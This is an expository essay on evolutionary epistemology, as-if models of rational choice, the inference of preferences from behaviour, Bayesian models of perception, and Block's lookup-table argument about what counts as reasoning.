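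The hypothesis about probability, which Riedl calls the "apparently true", is that a prediction that has come true will come true again. If a bell rings before each puff of air to the eye, the eye blinks at the bell after about a dozen repetitions. This inference isn't logically justified, but it protects the eye because most coincidences that keep recurring in nature are not accidents. The same inference misleads people when the repetition is accidental. For example, an investor whose friend has guessed the market correctly five times by luck may trust the sixth guess with his savings.

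According to the hypothesis of comparability, things that are alike in some ways will be alike in others. The chicks of hens and their relatives take cover from any dot that circles slowly overhead, which in the wild is probably a bird of prey. They also panic when a large fly crawls across the roof of their cage. Riedl's human example is someone who has seen only white swans and expects the next to be white. He argues that white is the only sensible bet because the swan could be any of countless other colours. This makes white a better guess than any other single colour, but not necessarily a likely one, and a traveller who has only been to Canada and Siberia will be wrong in Australia, where the native swans are black. Riedl worried more about comparisons of scale. A pedlar who doubles his weekly takings from 10 to 20 dollars, and later runs a company whose turnover doubles from 100 to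 200 billion, may think that the same thing has happened twice.

An experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) shows a useful inborn expectation about causes. They gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then fell ill avoided the flavour afterwards, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the light and noise. The rats behaved as if food causes sickness and external events cause pain, which is usually correct. On Jordan's account of Riedl, people also tend to think in "if-then" chains, which serves them badly in systems with feedback. For example, a fall in the number of hares reduces the number of foxes, which lets the hares recover, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

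The expectation of purposes is harder to illustrate in animals. A hare can run earlier if it treats a fox as heading for it rather than merely moving, but a simple rule about the direction of approach would work just as well. The expectation is easy to trigger in people. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a film of two triangles and a disc moving about, and all but one described the shapes as living beings that did things. Riedl himself was concerned with ideologies that see a purpose in the order of the whole world. The human eye helps correct that view, because although it looks like the work of an engineer, Riedl points out that the retina is in backwards. Light has to cross a layer of nourishing tissue and a layer of nerve cells before it reaches the cells that detect it. The squid's eye, which evolved separately, doesn't have this fault.

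The four hypotheses are plausible, but it is not clear what evidence would count against them. A gambler who bets on red after a run of blacks does the opposite of what the hypothesis of the apparently true predicts. Riedl could add a fifth hypothesis, that luck evens out. But if each new habit of thought gets its own inborn hypothesis, the theory describes people's habits without explaining them.

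### Survival and truth

An assumption that helped ancestors survive may still be false. Lorenz granted this, pointing out that ordinary notions of space, causality and substance fail in atomic physics. Riedl made a similar point about relativity: people picture space as three-dimensional and time as separate and one-dimensional, and Einstein showed that both are wrong. These errors did our ancestors no harm because they are noticeable only close to the speed of light. Lorenz, in *Moral-analoges Verhalten geselliger Tiere*, thought that even a completed science would be only a model of reality, drawn on a grid that never quite fits it.

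Lorenz compared the mind's picture of the world to a newspaper photograph made of coarse dots. The dots leave out a great deal, but each one is there because of something real in the scene. So inherited assumptions would give a simplified picture of the world rather than an invented one.

This works for omissions but not for false alarms. Suppose that being caught by a hawk is 1,000 times as bad for a chick as a needless dash for cover, and that a dash always saves it. Hiding then pays whenever the chance that the dot is a hawk is greater than 1 in 1,000. If 1 dot in 100 is a hawk, a chick that always hides pays 1 unit per dot, while a chick that never hides pays an average of

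1/100 × 1,000 = 10 units

Natural selection will favour the chick that treats every dot overhead as a hawk, although it is wrong 99 times out of 100. There is something there each time, as Lorenz's comparison requires, but the chick's "premise" that it is a hawk is nearly always false.

In *Like cats and dogs*, Alexander Riegler (2005) objects to the idea that an organ is a picture of its environment. He accepts Lorenz's remark that the hoof depicts the steppe, but only as a metaphor for the horse having solved the problem of moving across it. A problem can have several solutions, and camels and ostriches cope with dry open ground on very different feet. No one could work out the properties of the ground from one of those feet alone.

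Lorenz had a better argument than the photograph. He thought that different species are like independent witnesses to the same world, whom a judge trusts if their accounts agree in substance. His example was the water shrew, which learns a path by rote. It feels its way along step by step, links the movements together and eventually runs the route at speed. If the path loops back almost to where it started, the shrew doesn't notice and runs the whole loop, whereas a sewer rat soon finds the short cut. Both animals find their way home, although they deal with space in quite different ways.

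Agreement of this kind is evidence that there is something for both animals to get right. The evidence is weaker for animals such as shrews and rats, which may have inherited the same mistake from a common ancestor. Eyes are stronger evidence because squid and vertebrates evolved lenses separately. Neither case establishes that a particular assumption is true, and the example of the chicks shows why that needs separate evidence.

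### Taking the world for granted

The argument about witnesses assumes that shrews, rats and the space they move through exist, and the rest of the theory makes similar assumptions. Lorenz explains why people can know the world by describing fish, water and millions of years of selection, but he knows about these only through the human mind, whose reliability is in question.

Riedl met a version of this problem early on, when he sent the physiologist Bernhard Hassenstein a chapter about patterns of order he had found throughout the living world, including standard parts and hierarchies. Hassenstein replied that Riedl might be projecting patterns in his own thinking onto nature because he couldn't think in any other way. Riedl looked into it and found that human thought does have the same patterns. He reasoned that the match was too complex to be chance, so one must have caused the other.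 Because nature is older than thought, he concluded that nature had shaped thought.

That doesn't answer Hassenstein, because if Riedl was projecting his own patterns onto nature, he would find a close match between the two anyway. To rule this out, he would need evidence about nature that doesn't depend on the suspect patterns, such as predictions that could fail.

The usual defence is "hypothetical realism", a term that Riedl credits to the American psychologist Donald Campbell. It treats the existence of a real world as a hypothesis, justified by how well it explains things. Jordan reports Riedl's view that knowledge grows in a spiral rather than a circle, because each expectation is tested against experience and corrected before the next test. This answers the charge that the theory can never be corrected. It won't persuade a sceptic who doubts that there is an external world, because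 every turn of the spiral consists of more experience.

The theory has to answer that sceptic only if it is meant to justify human knowledge from scratch. An eye doctor uses her own eyes to study other people's, and nobody thinks this makes ophthalmology circular. Similarly, an explanation of why perception has the built-in assumptions it does can take the findings of physics and biology for granted, as other sciences do.

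### Hypothesis or disposition?

A chick has a disposition to run for cover when it sees a circling dot. It would be simpler to say this than to say that the chick holds the hypothesis "circling dots are hawks". Someone who holds a hypothesis can state it, doubt it and give it up, and the chick can do none of these.

Lorenz was aware of the difference, and in 1941 he qualified "inherited working hypotheses" with "so to speak". The word is defensible because dispositions and hypotheses develop in similar ways. On Riedl's account, mutation relates to selection as expectation relates to experience in an animal that learns, or as induction relates to deduction in science. *Popper versus Lorenz* compares adaptation with truth, since no organism is perfectly adapted and no theory can claim to be absolutely true. But a scientist survives when an experiment eliminates a theory, as Karl Popper stressed,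 whereas natural selection removes the animal. The comparison describes how populations change over time, so it doesn't show that anything inside a single chick works like a hypothesis.

For that, the assumption would have to be **represented**, not just **built in**. An assumption is built into a mechanism if the mechanism works well only where the assumption is true, but no part of the mechanism stands for it. A mechanism represents an assumption if some state inside it stands for the assumption, so that several processes can use that state and changing the state alters all of them in a way that makes sense.

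The lens of the eye is a clear case of the first kind. Riedl says the laws of optics are in the eye, though not written down as laws of refraction. The lens has the right shape to focus light, but no separate part of it represents the angle at which light bends. The tick seems similar. Her two checks pick out mammals very well, but they don't represent mammals in a way she could use for anything else. The shrew has learned a sequence of movements that happens to bring it close to its starting point, but it can't use that closeness. The rat can, if it takes the short cut because it has stored where the two places are, and not because it can smell the food from there.

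Human vision may represent the direction of the light. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch shaded shapes whose bumps and dents fitted a light source further to one side than they had assumed. Their judgements of shape shifted to match, and so did their judgements of how light or dark a surface was, a task they had not practised. A single stored estimate of the light's direction, used in both tasks, would explain this well, but training might instead have altered some early stage of vision that both tasks share.

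An animal's evolutionary history can't show which kind of assumption it has. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so two animals that behave alike will do equally well whatever goes on inside them. Storing an assumption separately is useful mainly if the animal may have to revise it, as a rat does when someone moves the food. A tick doesn't need separate storage, because mammals' body temperature stays at about 37°C throughout its life.

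## As-if models: what follows when behaviour fits a rational rule

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that inner workings needn't matter to a good theory of human behaviour, just as they don't matter to natural selection. He thought an observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the equations for the balls' paths, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody believes that the player does this, and he may say that he just figures out his shots. The predictions are still good because a player who couldn't get much the same results as the equations wouldn't be an expert.

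An **as-if model** predicts behaviour by supposing that the agent follows a rational rule, without claiming that it does. Friedman defended the theory that firms maximise their expected returns. Critics had asked businessmen how they set prices, and the answers didn't match the theory. He thought this was a poor test, like asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. In his view, firms that act like maximisers, whether from habit or by luck, prosper, while the others tend to fail.

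Friedman also imagined a theory that a tree's leaves arrange themselves as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. The theory correctly predicts where the leaves are densest. But he preferred the ordinary explanation, that sunlight helps leaves grow, because it belongs to a more general theory with more consequences to test.

The same preference makes sense for billiards. Suppose someone swaps the balls for heavier ones and tells the player the new weight. A player who calculated his shots would adjust for the new weight immediately, but one who had learned by practice would misjudge them until he got used to the change. The as-if model would wrongly predict that the practised player adjusts immediately, and an observer would need to know something about how he chooses his shots to expect these mistakes.

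Friedman may not have meant that inner workings never matter. Hoyningen-Huene argues in *Revisiting Friedman's F53* (2017) that several statements in Friedman's essay conflict with all the usual readings of it.

### What Savage proved

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had used the billiard player in a joint paper with Friedman in 1948, gave as-if models of choice their best-known mathematical support. His theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), is about someone choosing between acts whose outcomes depend on something uncertain, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. It assumes that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences obey certain axioms. The main ones are:

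- If she prefers act *f* to act *g*, and *g* to *h*, she prefers *f* to *h*.
- If two acts have the same outcome when it rains, her preference between them depends only on what happens when it is dry.
- If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers it in all weathers.
- If she would rather win £10 on rain than on her football team, she would also rather win £100 on rain than on the team.

The remaining axioms are more technical. One requires the world to contain arbitrarily improbable events, such as very long runs of heads.

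Savage proved that if her preferences obey the axioms, there is a probability P for every event and a utility *u* for every outcome such that she prefers *f* to *g* exactly when

Σ P(*f* leads to *x*) · *u*(*x*) > Σ P(*g* leads to *x*) · *u*(*x*)

Each sum runs over the possible outcomes *x*; integrals replace the sums when there are infinitely many outcomes. The two sides are the expected utilities of the acts. Only one set of probabilities works, and the utilities are fixed once a zero and a unit are chosen, as with temperature scales.

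We infer a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices. Imagine a wheel with 100 equal slots. If she is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if the wheel stops on one of 30 chosen slots, her probability of rain is .3. To measure utility, give a pen a utility of 0 and a bicycle a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a coat for certain and a ticket that wins the bicycle on 60 slots and the pen on the other 40, the coat's utility is .6.

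Saying that she maximises expected utility therefore means that her choices fit together in a particular way. The theorem holds whether she makes them by doing the sums, by going on her feelings, or by looking up each answer in an endless book that someone else compiled. *Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, quotes Savage's remark that people should judge his notion of probability by what it contributes to the theory of decision, although he hoped it would also match ordinary usage.

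A person's choices determine unique probabilities only if we assume, as Savage did, that an outcome has the same utility whatever the state of the world. Take a farmer who is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it stays dry. Savage's method gives rain a probability of ½. But she might think that rain has only a 1/3 chance, and that money would be worth twice as much to her if it rained because her hay would be ruined. She would still be indifferent, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

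The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that an agent's beliefs needn't even be probabilities. Suppose her degree of belief in an event is

b = 9P + 1

so that it runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. Heads and tails each get 5.5, which adds up to 11, although it is certain that one of them will happen. If she weights each utility by b − 1 instead of P, every total is nine times the expected utility, and she ranks all acts exactly as before. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's point, and concludes that some representations that fix the same preferences are psychologically different while others are only different ways of saying the same thing.

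### Salad or cake

The problem is worse when the observer isn't sure the agent is rational. If a diner always chooses salad over cake, for example, at least three explanations fit the behaviour.

| What she prefers | How she chooses | What she takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salad | Takes what she likes best | Salad |
| Cake | Takes what she likes least | Salad |
| Neither | Follows the rule "take the salad" | Salad |

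An experiment can help a little. Suppose the host announces that the diner will get whichever dish she doesn't point to. The salad-lover now points to the cake. So does the perverse cake-lover, because pointing to the cake gets her the dish she likes less. The rule-follower, if her rule is "point to the salad", still points to the salad and gets the cake. The experiment distinguishes the rule-follower from the other two, but not the salad-lover from the perverse cake-lover. And if the diner points to the cake, a longer rule that covers both situations would also fit her behaviour.

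Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They were interested in how a machine could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns reward functions into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. If π is her policy, meaning what she does in each situation, then any pair with

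*p*(*R*) = π

explains her behaviour. For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, there is a planner that connects them. The proof is trivial: take the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Watching her for longer won't help, because the proof already allows the observer to know what she would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three silly explanations then come out about as simple as any explanation can be:

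- She wants nothing, and simply does what she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always makes the worst choice.

To see why, suppose we have a program for a sensible planner and reward function. Adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns it into a program for her policy, and a few more lines turn that into any of the silly explanations. So if a psychologist finds a theory of her desires that makes her behaviour much shorter to describe, the silly explanations become shorter too.

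A sensible explanation usually needs extra information about which choices were mistakes and how bad they were. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, can influence how much they will pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include why this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, without proving it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the silly ones. The diner's case doesn't depend on this conjecture, because reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes very little code, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is nearly as simple.

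Someone who only wants to predict what the diner will do needn't worry about this. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the result, notes that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one people use. A host who wants to please the diner has a harder problem, because he has to decide which dish to serve.

Breaking the tie takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone. A common one is that people usually choose what they like and make random errors. In the standard formula, the odds of choosing salad over cake are

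exp(β · (*R*(salad) − *R*(cake)))

where β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If she takes salad 19 times out of 20, the odds are 19, and β times the difference in reward is ln 19, or about 2.94. That could mean a small difference and a careful chooser, or a large difference and a careless one. It could also mean a preference for cake and a negative β. Requiring β to be positive excludes the perverse cake-lover, but the requirement comes from the observer, who won't find it in the data.

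The assumption of random errors fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. An observer who relied on it would conclude that a smoker who has tried to quit for years loves smoking. Listening to what the smoker says would help, but the observer would then have to assume that his words are a better guide than his behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

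### Are utilities real?

One response to the diner example is that there is nothing more to find out about her preferences. If her utilities only summarise her choices, then calling her a cake-lover who perversely chooses what she likes least is equivalent to calling her a salad-lover, with the sign of every utility reversed.

Okasha (2016) writes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that economists typically treat probabilities and utilities as merely representing an agent's preferences (the behaviouristic view), while philosophers typically treat them as psychologically real (the mentalistic view). He thinks the mentalistic view is better for describing what people do, but that a theory of what people ought to do still needs the behaviouristic view.

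Advice needs the thinner notion of utility, in which utilities only summarise consistent choices. An adviser can then tell someone to choose consistently, and Savage's theorem shows that if she does, she will choose as if she were maximising expected utility. If utilities are instead real strengths of desire, the adviser has to explain why she should weight them by probability and add them up rather than avoid any act that might end very badly.

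Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism for explanation against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 argument for a "mindless economics", in which two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject matter. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived.

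Dietrich and List also argue that economists should provisionally accept that beliefs and preferences are real. They reason that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories can't do without, such as electrons, and that the best theories of economic choice can't do without something that plays the role of beliefs and preferences. These beliefs and preferences don't have to be conscious, because Dietrich and List identify mental states by what they do for the agent.

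The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who chooses the medium apple from a large, a medium and a small one. When only the medium and small apples are left to choose from, she takes the small one. No fixed ranking of apples produces both choices. She might be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in particular company. These explanations can fit the same choices, but they predict different answers if someone asks her why she chose as she did, and perhaps different behaviour when she is alone.

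Dietrich and List adopt a distinction between paramorphic models, which get the behaviour right with a process unlike the real one, and homeomorphic models, which get the process right as well. A model that is ratiomorphic only on Brunswik's reading could be either.

The comparison with electrons is weaker than the example of the apples. A physicist who looks for electrons could fail to find them, but an economist is guaranteed to find utilities for anyone whose choices obey Savage's axioms, whatever is going on in that person's head. Finding utilities is therefore not much evidence that they are real. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a different objection. It argues that if a mental state is defined by its role, a hypothesis about that state is just a hypothesis about which inputs lead to which outputs. The guest's answers to questions are outputs too, so this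 objection doesn't rule out the evidence that Dietrich and List want to use, but it makes the distinction between the two camps less clear.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, accepts the aim of explaining choices by beliefs and desires, but still recommends the behavioural reading of preference: treating preferences as a pattern in choices, then inferring the underlying desires from that pattern.

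### Catching a ball

Dietrich and List's argument does not apply when there are independent reasons to doubt a theory. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, think there are many such reasons. They complain that behavioural economists promise psychological realism but mostly add parameters to the old models. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people transform each probability and payoff in a lottery, multiply each pair and add up the products. They do the same for every other lottery and pick the one with the highest total. This takes even more calculation than maximising expected utility.

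Extra parameters also make it easy to fit data after the event. One version of prospect theory has five adjustable parameters. When these were fitted to people's choices in 100 pairs of gambles, the theory matched the majority's choice 99 per cent of the time. It matched only 75 per cent when the parameters were fixed in advance from an earlier study. The priority heuristic, which has no adjustable parameters, matched 85 per cent.

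The heuristic first compares the worst outcomes of the two gambles. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, it selects the gamble with the better worst outcome and stops. Otherwise it compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and then the largest prizes. Given a choice between a gamble that pays £500 or £2,000 and one that pays nothing or £2,500, it selects the first without considering the probabilities. That would be foolish if the second gamble were almost certain to pay £2,500, but Gigerenzer and the heuristic's other inventors intended it for gambles of similar expected value. In 2008 Eric Johnson and two colleagues recorded what information people looked at before choosing, and the pattern didn't fit the heuristic well. So the 85 per cent is a reason not to trust a good fit, but it doesn't show that people use the heuristic.

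Catching a ball is a better example of a real process that is simpler than the as-if model. An expert fielder gets to the right place as if he had solved the equations for the ball's flight, which involve factors such as its speed, its angle and the wind. But the physicist Seville Chapman worked out an easier way to get there in 1968.

Suppose a ball leaves the bat with upward speed *v* and horizontal speed *w*, and ignore air resistance. It lands after T = 2*v*/*g* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At time *t* its height is ½ *g t* (T − *t*), and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *w* (T − *t*). A fielder standing at the landing point looks up at the ball at an angle α, where

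tan α = ½ *g t* (T − *t*) / (*w* (T − *t*)) = *g t* / 2*w*

The factor T − *t* cancels, so tan α rises at a steady rate until the catch. If the fielder is in the wrong place, the rate changes. For a ball with an upward speed of 20 metres per second and a horizontal speed of 15, which lands about 61 metres away, the figures are:

| Where the fielder stands | tan α after 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | What he should do |
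| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 metres too far back | .27 | .50 | .61 | The rise is slowing, so run in |
| At the landing point | .33 | .65 | .98 | The rise is steady, so stay |
| 10 metres too far in | .42 | .96 | 2.57 | The rise is speeding up, so run back |

A fielder who adjusts his running so that tan α rises steadily will therefore reach the ball without knowing where it will land. Gigerenzer popularised a simpler version, the **gaze heuristic**, for a ball already high in the air. The fielder looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant.

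In the 1990s Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders running forwards or backwards for catches. The fielders ran at speeds that kept tan α rising at a nearly steady rate. They also tended to reach the landing point at the same time as the ball, whereas someone who could work out the spot in advance might have run there and waited. In 2009 Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren made virtual balls leave their normal paths in mid-flight, and the fielders' movements changed as Chapman's rule predicts. This is stronger evidence for the rule than successful catches of normal balls, which both the rule and the equations would produce.

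Fielders may still predict where some balls will land. Good baseball outfielders sometimes turn their backs on a ball and run towards where it will come down, which they couldn't do using the gaze heuristic. The evidence also doesn't show how the visual system keeps track of the angle. It could hardly be calculating tangents, so Chapman's rule is itself partly an as-if model, though much simpler than the equations of flight.

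In 2016 Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated the best strategy for a fielder who has limited vision and has to turn his head. In many cases the best strategy looked just like Chapman's rule, but for some fast balls it was to turn away and run. A scientist could therefore treat the heuristic either as a rival to the rational model or as the rational strategy for a fielder with human limits.

### Explaining why rather than how

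The psychologist John Anderson developed **rational analysis** around 1990. The researcher specifies a goal and the structure of the environment, makes minimal assumptions about the mind's limitations, and works out which behaviour would best achieve the goal. If people behave differently, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. The result is supposed to explain why a mental process works as it does, but leaves its mechanism open.

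Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to forgetting in 1991. If the goal of memory is to have information ready when it is likely to be needed, then memories should fade as the chance of needing them falls. They estimated that chance from outside the laboratory, for example by counting how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines. The chance that a word would appear on a given day fell with the time since its last appearance, steeply at first and then more slowly. Forgetting follows a curve of the same shape. The fit is impressive because Anderson and Schooler took the environmental curve from newspapers, so they were not free to choose it to suit the memory data.

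Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended the approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) by including the cost of thinking. They consider only the strategies that a brain could carry out, and look for the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and effort

Suppose someone starts from a guess that is 40 units too low and halves the remaining error with each step. She loses 1 point per unit of error and 3 points per step. Her total loss is 10 + 6 = 16 after two steps, 5 + 9 = 14 after three, and 2.5 + 12 = 14.5 after four. She should stop after three steps, with an answer that is still 5 units too low. An observer would see a bias towards the starting guess, but reducing it further would lose her more points than it saved. If she lost 6 points per step, she should stop after two and accept an error of 10.

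Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tested this prediction in 2018 by separately varying the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People moved further from their starting guess when the penalty for errors was high, and less far when the penalty for time was high. As with the headlines, the penalties weren't chosen afterwards to fit the answers.

Berg and Gigerenzer object to models that replace a problem people can't solve with a harder one that includes the costs of solving it. Lieder and Griffiths can answer that evolution or learning may have found the good strategy, so nobody has to work it out on the spot. A more serious difficulty is that almost any behaviour, including the diner's, is optimal for some set of goals and costs. Armstrong and Mindermann considered using resource rationality as a source of assumptions about how people plan, but thought this would be extremely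 difficult in practice and would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for.

### Bayesian models and the brain

Bayesian models of the mind apply this kind of analysis to perception and thought. They suppose that people combine what they expected with new evidence according to Bayes' rule:

probability of a hypothesis after the evidence ∝ probability before it × probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true

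For example, faint moving patterns often look slower than bold ones. Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this in 2002 by supposing that the visual system expects things to move slowly and relies on this expectation more when the image is poor. Suppose the expected speed is 0, with a variance of 4, and all the distributions are normal. If the variance of the measurement is σ², the perceived speed is

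measured speed × 4 / (4 + σ²)

This is 80 per cent of the measured speed for a bold pattern with σ² = 1, and 50 per cent for a faint one with σ² = 4. The weighting is the same as for combining vision with touch, except that an expectation replaces one of the senses.

In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called "Bayesian Fundamentalism", the attempt to explain behaviour from the environment alone, without claims about mental representations or processes, and compared it to behaviourism. They argued that Bayes' rule is simple, so the interesting content of a model is in the modeller's hypotheses and expectations, which modellers should defend as claims about the mind. Nick Chater and several other Bayesians replied that nobody was a fundamentalist in this sense, and that many Bayesians did study processes.

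Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that Bayesian modellers seldom compared their models with non-Bayesian ones, and that they could choose expectations to fit data they had already seen. In speed perception, for example, faint patterns can look faster than bold ones at high speeds, which an expectation of slowness doesn't explain. A modeller could add an assumption that does, but unless there is independent evidence for it, the model will only have been made to fit the data.

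Griffiths and three colleagues replied that Bayesian models are meant to explain why people behave as they do, and that Bayesians rarely claim that people are optimal or that the brain calculates with Bayes' rule. Bowers and Davis answered that many published papers seemed to make both claims. By then both sides agreed that a model's good fit to behaviour doesn't show how the brain produces that behaviour, and they differed mainly over what Bayesians had claimed.

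Researchers have since looked for probabilities directly in the brain. In 2020 Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of two monkeys that had to decide whether a tilted pattern came from a narrow or a wide range of tilts. The best decision depends on how uncertain the monkey is about the tilt. The researchers used the neurons' activity to estimate how likely each possible tilt was on each trial. The spread of this estimate, which measures uncertainty, helped predict the monkeys' decisions, even among trials with the same image contrast. If uncertainty were only built into the monkeys' habits, its trial-to-trial changes in the cortex shouldn't have improved the predictions. But the evidence is only correlational, and something else may have affected both the neurons and the decisions.

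In a 2025 experiment on mice, Adam Lowet and colleagues varied the average size of a reward and its variability separately. They found neurons in the striatum, a region involved in learning about rewards, whose activity carried information about the variability. Destroying the dopamine inputs to this region disrupted that information but left information about the average reward intact. This is good evidence that mouse brains track more than the average reward, but it doesn't show that they apply Bayes' rule to that information.

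Also in 2025, Charles Findling and colleagues in the International Brain Laboratory published a study of mice that had to report whether a pattern appeared on the left or the right. The pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, and the favoured side switched without warning. The mice learned which side was more likely and used this to improve their decisions. The researchers could read the mice's expectation from activity in at least 20 to 30 per cent of the brain regions they examined, including early visual areas. The mice's behaviour fitted a running average of their own recent choices better than it fitted the more complex ideal Bayesian method, which works out the expectation from where the patterns had appeared and how often the sides switched.

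## What makes a process reasoning, and a reason the agent's own

A fielder who follows Chapman's rule and a physicist who solves the equations can reach the same spot by different methods, and both can think. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a method that he thought would involve no thinking, even if a machine using it behaved just as a thinking person would.

The machine takes part in typed conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list all those in which the second speaker's contributions are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The machine then works like this:

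1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine carries on like this until the hour is up. It has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. If the judge asks whether the streets are wet, given that it has rained and that rain makes streets wet, the machine answers "yes", but nothing in it serves as a premise. It gives that answer because a programmer put "yes" after the question on the tape.

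People already judge the intelligence of a performance partly by how it is produced. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game. An onlooker who learns the trick stops thinking of him as a genius, although his moves are just as good.

Block's view, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. The processing doesn't have to resemble ours. He would call Martians intelligent if they wrote good journal articles, even if the machinery in their heads were quite different. He excludes only processing that is too simple, and admits he can't say exactly how rich the processing has to be.

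### A table larger than the universe

Nobody could build Block's table. He cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical version that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then vary, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

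Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this but asks how long a conversation such a table could handle in the actual universe. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. Shieber generously assumes that every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres can store one bit, so that the universe holds fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit per letter, so the number of things a judge might type roughly doubles with each letter. The longest text for which the table could cover every possibility is therefore

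log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 letters

or about 140 words on Shieber's rounding, which takes less than a minute to say. Further calculations by Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, give 37 seconds, or 27 after allowing for the time that signals take to cross the store. A universe ten times as wide would add only about 0.6 seconds. A table that filled a sphere a mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

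A judge can expose the machine without trying every question. Suppose she picks 100 at random. On Shieber's figures, a machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible questions would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of answering more than 75 of the 100 sensibly.

Block and Shieber can both be right. An hour of sensible conversation is excellent evidence that the other party isn't using Block's table, even though sensible conversation doesn't define intelligence. It is weaker evidence against other tricks. Block suggests combining a much smaller table with the methods of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning statements into questions. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out such a hybrid, which might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and rambles.

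*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows that it isn't intelligent, so nobody needs to look inside. That would be a good answer if some question always exposed the machine. A judge could ask about this morning's news, for example, but Block points out that the programmers could make the machine imitate a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years.

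McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table would be stupid. If researchers one day modelled a human mind as an ordinary program, automatic rewriting rules could turn that program into a table without anyone thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should also credit the table with them.

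This does undermine the idea that the machine's wit must belong to its programmers. But Block's verdict also rests on the claim that looking things up is too elementary to be thinking. He says a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. Multiplication tables support him. If a program multiplies every pair of numbers up to 12 and prints the results, someone who reads an answer off the sheet isn't multiplying, even though multiplying produced the sheet.

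### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Ruling out table lookup leaves open what reasoning requires. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts from an everyday case. A man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly.

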